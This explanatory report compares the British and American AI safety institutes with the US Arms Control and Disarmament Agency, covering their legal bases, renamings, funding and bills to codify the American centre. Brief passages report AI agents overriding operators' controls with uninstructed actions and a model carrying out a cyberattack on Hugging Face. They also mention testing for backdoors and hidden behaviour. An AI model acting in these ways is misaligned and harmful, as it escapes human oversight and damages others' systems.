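# The Durability of AI Safety Institutes Compared with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

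## Three government bodies and what happened to them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and shares its findings with officials and developers. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in November 2023. Both governments removed "safety" from the names in 2025, and the American body changed its name again in autumn 2026, but both bodies are still operating.

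In 1961 the US Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to work full time on limiting nuclear and other weapons. ACDA lasted a little over 37 years, through times when the public feared nuclear war and times when few people thought about it. Congress then abolished it and moved its work into the State Department. AI safety institutes are about three years old, and ACDA is a useful comparison because its history is complete.

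### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

President Kennedy signed the Arms Control and Disarmament Act on 26 September 1961. The act made the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) responsible for conducting research to support arms control policy, preparing for and managing American participation in international negotiations, informing the public, and taking part in any inspection systems set up by future treaties. ACDA was a separate agency, but its director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state, and did much of the job under the secretary's direction.

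ACDA officials helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Gerard Smith, then ACDA's director, led the American delegation to the talks with the Soviet Union that produced the missile limits of 1972. Once treaties were in force, ACDA came to report regularly to Congress on whether the parties were complying.

Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in a very large spending act that became law on 21 October 1998, after years of dispute over how many foreign policy agencies the country needed. Counsel Stack's *Abolition of United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* reproduces the clause: "The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is abolished." The abolition took effect on 1 April 1999. The same act transferred ACDA's functions to the secretary of state, and treaty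 work continued inside the State Department.

### The US institute

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. The order gave the Commerce Department many tasks involving testing and guidelines, and within days the department announced a US AI Safety Institute to do much of this work. The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of scientists and engineers who specialize in measurement. The institute's initial responsibilities included standards for testing the safety and security of AI models, methods for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. The administration also had NIST form a consortium around the institute, which launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, according to The National (2026).

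Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Order 14110, which had prompted the institute's creation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute continued to exist. Three days after the revocation, he signed a replacement that, according to NIST's summary, also directed a review of actions taken under the old order that might obstruct the new policy.

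The institute first changed its name that June, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), published on Friday 6 June, dates the statement to that Tuesday, 3 June 2025. CAISI stayed inside NIST. Lutnick made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It would evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in adversaries' AI systems. It would also represent the United States abroad against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

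The second renaming is harder to date. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued the same day, describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not mention CAISI or any other body that would need a new name.

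NIST still moved quickly. Its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last edited on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The center's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name but doesn't date the change. The new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The renaming therefore very probably took place between 29 September and 12 October 2026 as a result of the order, though the link to the order is an inference. The new name also goes beyond what the order required, since swapping the terms would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The duties on the center's page are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

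CAISI was active in late November 2026, under an acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. On 8 November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the post still had no permanent holder. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

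The same story says the center has stopped publishing its research. That seems right for its reports on how particular AI systems performed, whose disappearance members of Congress asked about in August, but too broad if it includes guidance. On 16 October the center had joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, breaks its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. On 24 November NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites public comment on another CAISSI draft until 22 February.

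### The UK institute

OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces the British body to the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce. In November 2023, around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and share information with other governments, companies and researchers. The OECD calls it the world's first government-backed body of its kind.

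Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich on 14 February 2025. The OECD's entry on the institute dates the change to January, but the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is dated 14 February. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, although the announcement gave it a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The OECD entry, last updated on 28 July 2026, lists the institute as active.

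### What the institutes do with a model

Model evaluation means giving an AI model tasks under controlled conditions and measuring what it does. To test for hacking ability, for example, testers give the model a series of practice break-ins of rising difficulty on computers that hold nothing of value, sometimes with the developer's safety filters switched off. They count how many it completes and compare the result with those of earlier models or human specialists. They may also test its safeguards by trying to persuade the model to comply with requests it normally refuses.

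A model's test score is less informative for biological weapons, because what matters is whether the model makes a person more dangerous. Testers call this uplift, meaning the help someone gets from the model beyond what books and a search engine would give them. One way to measure it is to give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare their results.

Success on a test shows that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a better prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. Testing agents adds another difficulty. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

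Neither institute can make a developer cooperate, fine one that declines, or delay a release. Lutnick's 2025 statement and NIST's current page both provide for "voluntary agreements" with developers, and the ten practices of October 2026 are also voluntary. The British institute is not a regulator either, and it tests unreleased models because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let it. The Associated Press contrasts this with road safety, where the federal agency that crash-tests cars also sets the standards carmakers must meet.

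Order 14110 did require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, but to the Commerce Department rather than the institute, and that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. CAISI can also test some models without the developer's permission. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

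### Legal and budget terms

A statute, called an Act of Parliament in Britain, is a law passed by the legislature. It stands until the legislature changes or repeals it. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a president's written directive to officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action. The next president can revoke it with a signature. Britain has no close equivalent. A minister can create or rename a unit inside a department by deciding to do so and announcing it.

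The order of September 2026 shows what a president can and cannot change without Congress. Trump could tell agencies which words to use in what the order calls "non-statutory documents", but he could not change the words in statutes. The order therefore used the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one to propose to Congress.

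The US Congress normally funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that permits spending on the program, often up to a stated sum, and then a separate law, an appropriation, that provides the money. Congress did both for ACDA by name, while the US institute gets its money through NIST.

The British government puts its spending plans, the Supply Estimates, to the House of Commons, and a Supply and Appropriation Act then gives them legal force. Britain has no regular authorization stage, but under a 1932 convention ministers should normally obtain a specific act for a function that will continue from year to year.

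### The record to November 2026

| | ACDA | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding** | 26 September 1961 | November 2023 | November 2023, out of a taskforce of April 2023 |
| **Legal basis** | Statute: the Arms Control and Disarmament Act | Commerce Department decision after Executive Order 14110; no founding statute | Ministerial decision; no founding statute |
| **Parent department** | None: a separate agency, whose director worked under the secretary of state's direction | Department of Commerce, through NIST | DSIT |
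| **Renamings** | None | CAISI, 3 June 2025; CAISSI, probably between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | AI Security Institute, 14 February 2025 |
| **Latest known status** | Abolished on 1 April 1999; functions now in the State Department | Active on 24 November 2026, under an acting director | Active in July 2026 |

A government body can end in at least three ways. It can be abolished outright. A larger department can absorb it, in which case the separate institution disappears but its tasks and many of its staff may carry on. Or it can keep its offices and budget while its purpose changes, until it no longer does what it was set up to do, and this can happen without an announcement. ACDA was abolished in law and absorbed in practice. Neither AI institute has been abolished, but both have sat inside a department from the start, so it is harder to tell from a change of name or reporting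 line which of these endings, if any, is under way.

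## What it means for such an institute to survive

On 1 April 1999 ACDA ceased to exist and its staff became State Department employees, who continued to work on the same treaties. Whether that counts as survival depends on what one hoped to keep. A government body can keep or lose at least five things separately, and each requires different evidence.

1. Legal existence. A body exists in law while some statute, order or departmental decision establishing it is in force. The test is to find that document or, for a unit that never had one of its own, to check whether its department still lists it.
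2. Functions. These are the jobs the body was set up to do. The test is to write down its duties before a change and find out who, if anyone, performs each of them afterwards, under whatever name.
3. Expertise. The test is to compare the staff before and after. How many of the people with long experience still work on the subject, and does the government replace those who leave?
4. Independent voice. A body has one if it can tell decision makers or the public something its superiors would rather it didn't. The test is a documented case in which it did so. A right to speak that nobody has used is weaker evidence.
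5. Influence. The test is a particular decision that came out differently because of the body's advice or findings. A seat at the meetings where officials decide is a weaker sign, though much easier to check.

The tests get harder to apply further down the list. Anyone can look up a statute, but showing that a president would have decided differently without ACDA requires knowing what people argued in closed meetings, and most of the witnesses worked for the agency. Influence also matters most to someone worried about nuclear war or dangerous AI. The other four matter largely because a body without them will struggle to influence anything for long.

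### The merger of 1999

ACDA failed the legal test, and Congress even removed the agency from its own founding act. According to the U.S. Code, the 1998 law replaced the words "creating a new agency of peace to deal with" in the 1961 act with "addressing" and deleted the Code's definition of "Agency". The rest of the act's statement of purpose stayed in force, so the law still set out what the government should do about arms control but no longer provided a separate agency to do it.

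The functions fared much better. USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999) transcribes a press briefing from ACDA's final day, in which John Holum, its last director, explained where the functions were going. The table combines his account with the changes to the statute.

| What ACDA had | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Arms control work | Went to a new Bureau of Arms Control |
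| Nonproliferation work (stopping the spread of weapons to more countries) | Went to a new nonproliferation bureau |
| Reviewing whether countries comply with treaties | Went to the office of the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security |
| The director's role as senior adviser to the president and the secretary of state | Went to the same under secretary |
| The director's direct access to the president | Lapsed; the under secretary communicates through the secretary of state |
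| Legal work on arms control | Went to State, with two new legal adviser posts |
| Informing the public about arms control | Stayed in the 1961 act, as a duty of the secretary of state |
| The post of director | Lapsed |
| The Scientific and Policy Advisory Committee | Lapsed; Congress repealed the section governing it |

Holum counted three new bureaus replacing four at ACDA and one at State. The third was a political-military bureau for traditional security matters. Dean Rust, an ACDA official who helped plan the merger, counted only two new bureaus because State already had a political-military bureau. His account is in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews former American diplomats. The State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control* also gives the number as two at first and three later. The disagreement is over which bureaus count as new and doesn't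 affect where the work went.

The Arms Control Association reported that under the 1997 plan, the new bureaus would also take over talks on conventional forces in Europe from State's European bureau and the funding of some international agreements from its international organizations bureau. Holum added that leadership on nonproliferation would return to State from the National Security Council. On paper, the new bureaus had a wider range of work than ACDA had brought.

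Very little of ACDA's work duplicated the State Department's. Holum said that ACDA negotiated treaties among many countries, while State used those treaties to press individual governments to comply. After the merger, someone still had to do nearly all of ACDA's work, so there was little opportunity to save money by cutting staff.

The expertise also survived the day of the merger. The State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report Submitted by President Clinton to the Congress* (1998) promised a position for every employee who transferred and planned no layoffs. Rust recalled that about 200 people moved from ACDA to join 50 or 60 already working on these issues at State, and that nobody lost a job. Holum said many had spent 15 to 25 years on the same subjects. Government Executive's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999) noted that the merger brought no immediate cuts in personnel,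 although Senator Jesse Helms, its main champion in Congress, had promised that abolishing three agencies would save $1.8 billion over four years.

Keeping people is only part of keeping expertise, however. At ACDA, Rust could weigh in on perhaps 15 topics a week, across both nuclear export rules and treaties, but at State he had to choose between the two. The Arms Control Association's editorial on the merger, *Not with a bang but a whimper*, raised a slower problem. It said the new posts would attract career diplomats, and it doubted that the new office would retain the technical knowledge and institutional memory ACDA had built up.

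The merger itself did most of its damage to ACDA's independent voice. Holum gave two examples of the old agency disagreeing with the State Department. In the late 1960s it supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the department's resistance. Later it argued that the president could no longer certify that Pakistan wasn't pursuing nuclear weapons. American aid to Pakistan depended on that certification, and the State Department officials responsible for relations with Pakistan objected. President George H. W. Bush eventually agreed with ACDA. If ACDA's argument helped persuade him, the Pakistan case meets the test for influence as well as the test for voice.

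After the merger, the under secretary could still attend the meetings and disagree. But Holum admitted that it was "a bigger step" for an under secretary to oppose the secretary, and he expected dissent only on important issues. He had been nominated for the under secretary's job and had reason to present the arrangement favorably, which makes his admission more credible. Rust said that if the secretary sided with one of State's regional bureaus against the arms control staff, the matter ended there, whereas ACDA could have taken it to the president. ACDA directors seldom used that right against a secretary of state, but officials may compromise earlier when they know an opponent can appeal.

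ACDA was losing influence inside the government before April 1999, but it was still getting important things done. In its editorial, the Arms Control Association says the Clinton administration had already marginalized the agency by leaving senior posts empty and excluding it from key meetings. Stephen Ledogar, who represented the United States at disarmament talks in Geneva until 1997, told ADST that ACDA was "under attack and crippled" after the 1994 elections and that its best people began to leave. Yet the association also credits ACDA with leading two of the period's main successes, the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the negotiation of a ban on nuclear tests.

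Rust found that the merger improved his everyday access, because State's country specialists, who had sometimes ignored him when he called from ACDA, now listened. But under President George W. Bush the department's whole role in arms control shrank, and after another reorganization Rust judged that its nuclear arms control function had been "virtually eliminated". Rust preferred an independent agency, but he thought an administration's policies, and how well ACDA's director worked with the secretary of state, mattered more than structure. An independent ACDA might have fared no better under the same president. According to the editorial, the agency's directors under Reagan were as often opponents of arms control as supporters.

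### The renamings of 2025

The AI institutes look like a much easier case. Each stayed in the same department, and neither government presented the change as a closure or a staff cut. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Peter Kyle had said much the same about the British change.

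Both institutes pass the legal test, but it is an easy test for them. Neither has a founding statute to repeal, so there may never be a date on which either one clearly ends. A department could let such a unit run down for years while still listing it.

The American and British institutes kept most of their functions. The American center continued to test models for dangerous abilities, although Lutnick's list of its duties left out authenticating AI-generated content and added opposing burdensome foreign regulation. The British institute's remit moved slightly toward criminal misuse and away from bias. Few duties changed, but the changes could matter more if the new duties take up most of the staff's time, which a list of duties can't show.

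A renaming doesn't require anyone to leave, so it is reasonable to assume at first that the specialists stayed. But people who dislike a new direction can resign one at a time, so an institute can lose expertise without announcing a layoff. Carson's statement ended with a warning that lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority for its mission.

The institutes never had access to the president comparable to the ACDA director's. Their independent voice came mainly from publishing the results of their model tests. They could still do this after they were renamed, so an observer in the summer of 2025 could fairly have concluded that both had kept that voice. The American center stopped publishing its reports on particular systems only later, without any change to its legal position.

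Influence is the hardest to judge. Companies submit their models voluntarily, so evidence of influence would be a developer fixing or delaying a model because of an institute's findings, or a government relying on them in a decision. Lutnick made CAISI industry's main point of contact, which gave its staff a chance to be heard but didn't establish that anyone would act on what they said. The renamings of 2025 therefore show that the institutes still legally exist, but leave open the more important question of whether they have influence.

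### How political scientists count dead agencies

Political scientists who have tried to measure how often government agencies end have had to decide how to treat cases like these. The traditional view was that agencies almost never end. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976) gave this view some support by examining units of the federal executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 421 agencies in the data, 27 had ended, or about 6 percent. The loss was about 15 percent of the agencies that existed in 1923, which is still low for half a century.

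Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two years half a century apart, so he missed any agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that such omissions make agencies look more durable than they are. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be more vulnerable.

Lewis instead followed every agency founded between 1946 and 1997 that appeared in the United States Government Manual, the government's official directory, excluding categories such as advisory commissions and research institutions. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Either result is very different from Kaufman's. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations end and was surprised to find the highest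 average rate in the American federal government, ahead of private business.

Lewis started with the manual's list of terminated agencies and removed those that had only changed their names or moved whole into a larger agency. He counted the rest as dead, either because the government had eliminated the agency along with all its functions or because the agency had changed its name, location and functions together. In the second case, he noted, the staff and some of the work carry on. He also observed that when Congress terminates an agency, it usually hands the functions to another one. When it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a board in the Transportation Department to do the commission's remaining work. The 59 percent death rate therefore measures how often agencies lose their identity, which must be much more common than the government ceasing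 to do their work.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed the data after removing agencies meant to be temporary and making some corrections. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57 percent) had ended, and the median survival time was 12 years. Their definition of termination was slightly stricter because it also required a change in the agency's personnel and organization. They acknowledged that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still exists in law, but set such cases aside, partly because they thought them rare and partly because legal termination often follows.

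Whether ACDA counts as having survived depends on these rules. The editorial on its end described a transfer "lock, stock and barrel", and an agency that moves whole into a larger one survives by Lewis's definition. But the merger mixed ACDA's staff with State's and divided them among bureaus with different names, so it probably counts as a death. The closest comparison in Lewis's article is the National Biological Service, which he treats, a little cautiously, as an example of termination even though most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The stricter definition of 2004 makes the case harder, because ACDA's organization changed while its personnel largely didn't. ACDA's end doesn't affect the figures, because both datasets stop in December 1997, when it was still operating and would have counted as a survivor.

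The AI institutes are easier to classify. A new name in the same location isn't a death under either definition, even if some duties change. If every merger and new name counted as an ending, ACDA and both institutes would all be dead. Lewis wrote that the death rate might be higher still if it included agencies whose missions had changed so much that they had become fundamentally different. Neither AI institute would be likely to appear in a dataset like his, because he counted only American agencies and left out research institutions and offices too small for the manual.

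With that caution, the findings about when agencies end are still useful. Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, and it was lower for agencies that Congress had created by statute. The US institute faced both of the higher risks in 2025, because it was founded under Biden and Republicans now held the White House and Congress. It also had no statute to protect it. It continued under a new name, a change Lewis would not have recorded.

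Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, peaks about five years after its founding, and then declines unevenly. They argue that this is because politicians need time to learn whether an agency works. Failures that make the news are rare, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so it can make sense to wait for more evidence. The pattern remained when they accounted for changes of party, which suggests that it isn't just the result of an agency's original supporters losing power after a few years. The timing of the peak is uncertain, because the data don't show a clear difference between the risk in year two and the risk in year five. ACDA had passed the peak years by the late 1960s. The AI institutes turned three in November 2026, so if the American pattern applies to them at all, they are in the period of highest risk.

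## Creation by statute and creation by executive decision

Agencies that Congress created by statute were less likely to end than the others Lewis studied, and there are several plausible reasons. A president can't close a statutory body alone, because only Congress can repeal the law behind it. The law also gives the body duties, which its superiors must let it carry out. Finally, closing it requires a public vote in Congress, which gives its supporters warning and a chance to object.

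Congress abolished ACDA even though the agency had statutory protection for its whole life, while the US institute has never had that protection and is still operating. Two cases are too few to settle whether a statute helps an agency last.

### ACDA's protection, 1961 to 1996

When Kennedy took office, the government already had a small office for arms control, the U.S. Disarmament Administration, which the Eisenhower administration had set up inside the State Department in 1960. Kennedy asked Congress for a separate agency instead. According to the Arms Control Association's 1997 editorial *In Memoriam*, he did so because he and his advisers expected the State Department's diplomats to put relations with friendly governments first, and thought the Defense Department was too used to seeking security by building weapons.

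The 1961 act established ACDA outside both departments and set its functions and the director's role as adviser to the president. It also created the agency's senior posts, which the president filled with the Senate's consent. But the act couldn't make a president listen to the agency or choose a director who believed in arms control.

The State Department wanted to absorb ACDA from the start of the Clinton administration in 1993. If ACDA had been created by executive decision, the president might have been able to transfer it with a signature. Because it was created by statute, a merger would have needed a new law from a Congress in which the agency had influential friends. Clinton decided that summer to keep ACDA independent, and in April 1994 he signed the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Act, which strengthened it. The act made the director principal adviser on nonproliferation as well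 as arms control, and gave the agency primary responsibility for managing American participation in arms control negotiations. ACDA's supporters were able to respond to the attempt to close it by expanding its role because there was already a founding act to amend.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and Jesse Helms, who called ACDA and its mission "Cold War relics", became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He wanted to fold ACDA and two other agencies, which handled foreign aid and public information abroad, into the State Department. The department proposed a similar plan during Vice President Gore's "reinventing government" project. Holum wrote in his 2005 article *Looking Back* that he fought "hard and successfully" inside the executive branch in 1995 and 1996 to keep ACDA separate. In April 1996, Clinton vetoed a foreign affairs bill that would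 have forced him to close at least one of the three agencies, and the House failed to override the veto.

In 1993 the need for Congress's consent had helped protect ACDA from the State Department, but by 1996 the president was protecting it from Congress. Under the statute, ACDA could be abolished only if Congress and the president agreed or two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him, and for four years neither happened.

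### The bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention

Clinton and Helms agreed in 1997 because each had something the other wanted. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and use of chemical weapons, was due to take effect on 29 April. Clinton needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, and Helms's committee was blocking a vote. On 18 April Clinton announced that ACDA would merge into the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty six days later, by 74 votes to 26.

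The Arms Control Association described the agency's end as "part of the price" of the treaty, while the administration presented it as a planned part of its government reforms. Both accounts are partly true. Helms had leverage over the treaty, but two successive secretaries of state, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, had wanted to absorb the agency anyway, which is why the Arms Control Association called it "an easy sacrifice."

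Holum also attributes the collapse of resistance to the statute, which required Senate confirmation for ACDA's assistant directors. All four posts were vacant in 1997, and Helms, who had just won re-election, could hold up the nominations for as long as he liked. Holum expected this to make the agency ineffective whether or not it stayed independent. He kept independence open as an option but began talking to Albright about a "friendly merger".

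ACDA's statutory posts were supposed to give the agency standing in Washington. Because the Senate had to confirm the appointees, the posts also gave one hostile chairman a way to weaken the agency without repealing any law. An office whose staff the department hires directly avoids this problem, but the department can replace them as easily as it hired them.

Congress still had to pass a law, and that took another year and a half. A separate bill to reorganize the foreign affairs agencies reached Clinton in October 1998, but it also restricted funding for overseas groups involved in abortion, and he vetoed it on 21 October. The same day, he signed the omnibus spending act, which contained the reorganization without the abortion restrictions. According to Counsel Stack's citation, the sentence abolishing ACDA appears more than 750 pages into the printed law. Under the act, ACDA would end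 on 1 April 1999 unless the president completed the merger earlier under a reorganization plan.

Congress voted publicly on the omnibus act, but a member who wanted to save ACDA would have had to vote against money for a large part of the government. The Arms Control Association had complained in 1997 that Clinton was moving to abolish the agency "without serious congressional or public debate", and the final vote did little to change that. Requiring a public vote protects a body best when legislators vote on that body alone, but Congress now passes much of its legislation in large packages.

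The statute delayed ACDA's abolition and helped the agency get better terms. About six years passed between the State Department's first attempt at a merger and the merger itself, long enough for ACDA to finish its work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban. Holum also negotiated what he called "extraordinary provisions" to preserve an arms control voice inside the department, including an indirect line to the president. He would have had much less to bargain with if the secretary could have closed the agency by memo. The statute also meant that Helms had to offer something in return for ACDA's abolition.

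### The same work without a statute

The State Department's 2005 reorganization gives some idea of how much protection the old act had provided. The merger had left arms control and nonproliferation in separate bureaus, which the department now proposed to combine. According to Holum, it originally planned to notify the relevant congressional committees that it was moving some money between accounts. Unless a committee chairman or senior minority member objected, it could then combine the bureaus without further review by Congress.

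David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, heard about the plan and made clear he would resist it. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, held off. Holum and Albright wrote to the committees, arguing that so large a change should go through the legislative process. But Powell's successor, Condoleezza Rice, revived the plan, and the department combined the bureaus later that year.

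Ending ACDA had taken years of struggle, a bargain over a treaty and an act of Congress, while merging the bureaus that inherited its work took months, and the main obstacle was one congressman's objection. Holum was defending a structure he had designed and may have exaggerated the merger's likely harm, but his description of the procedure shows how little a department needs to do to rearrange units that no statute protects.

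### How the US institute outlived its order

The US institute began with even less protection than those bureaus, yet it outlasted Order 14110 because it was legally separate from the order. Trump's revocation canceled the order's instructions to the Commerce Department, but NIST still had authority from Congress to work on AI standards and testing. Commerce would have had to decide separately to close the institute.

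Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it, and by January 2026 the administration openly favored making it permanent. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that codification was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". He wanted the center to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that institutions created by executive decision are durable. It shows that work begun under an order can continue after the order is revoked. But the institute survived because the people who could have closed it found a use for it, and nothing in the law would have stopped them from closing it.

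The lack of a statute may also have helped the institute survive, which counts against assuming that a body is always safer in law. Lutnick could drop the word "safety", which the new administration disliked, without asking Congress to amend a law. If Congress had passed an act in 2024 establishing an "AI Safety Institute" with duties that reflected the Biden administration's concerns, the Republicans who controlled the White House and both chambers in 2025 might have repealed it. An act that was hard to amend could have left them choosing between keeping an institute they disliked and abolishing it. This is speculation, and a Republican Congress might equally have left a minor statute alone.

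### Bills to codify the center

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led much of the House's work on AI, argued for codification at the same January hearing. He said that the institute had done many of the same things under both administrations, and that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of a founding statute. The three most prominent differ in how much they would do beyond codifying the institute.

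| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Great American AI Act | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Introduced 26 February 2026 | Draft released 4 June 2026 | Introduced 18 June 2026 |
| **Lead sponsors** | Senators Young (R), Cantwell (D), Blackburn (R) and Hickenlooper (D) | Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Representative Obernolte (R) |
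| **The center's main work** | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems | Voluntary guidelines, evaluation of AI systems, tracking AI progress | Evaluation of AI systems for security risks, support for voluntary standards |
| **Progress found** | In committee | Split into separate bills | Approved unanimously in committee, 25 June 2026 |

The Senate bill is the oldest. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, as MeriTalk noted when the four senators reintroduced it, but that Congress ended without passing it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center and lists 17 functions for it. Several are expected, such as supporting adversarial tests of AI systems and examining safeguards against their use for biological or chemical weapons. Others are less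 related to model evaluation, such as keeping a list of occupations that need more training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud.

The list also includes methods for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, work that Lutnick left out of the center's duties in 2025. If the bill passed, a secretary could no longer drop that work with a press statement. But codification can also make a recent change harder to reverse. The Office of Sen. Todd Young (2026) says the new version reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. A later administration that wanted to return to the original 2023 mission might have to ask Congress first.

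The Great American AI Act was far more ambitious. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for the center for fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the government, and would block state laws on how companies develop such models. The contents page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) puts the center in the first title, on the governance of frontier AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the same title contained the limits on state law, which drew more opposition than anything else in the draft.

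As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and the part about the center became H.R. 9363. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million over six years, compared with $300 million over three years in the draft. That $20 million, if appropriated, would still be twice what Congress allowed the center in 2026.

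Hardly anyone defended the smaller figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on hiring specialists. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's chairman said the right figure might be higher than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want the sum to endanger the bill later.

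Support for more money grew over the summer. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Kratsios told the same committee in July that the center needed resources to attract experts who could earn far more at private companies. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have voted for the $100 million. The July hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency.

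### What H.R. 9363 would and wouldn't fix in law

The House Science Committee took up its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the whole text of the original bill. It would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director would have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and its adversaries, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers, support voluntary standards, and compare American AI with that of rival countries. The bill would give the center no regulatory power but would guarantee the director a place in any White House process on AI policy.

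These duties would be binding, and a secretary who stopped all evaluations would be breaking the law. But the director "may" make an evaluation public and is not required to, so CAISI could have stopped releasing its reports on particular systems in 2026 without violating this bill. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text drafted for introduction, did require the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute dropped that requirement six days later.

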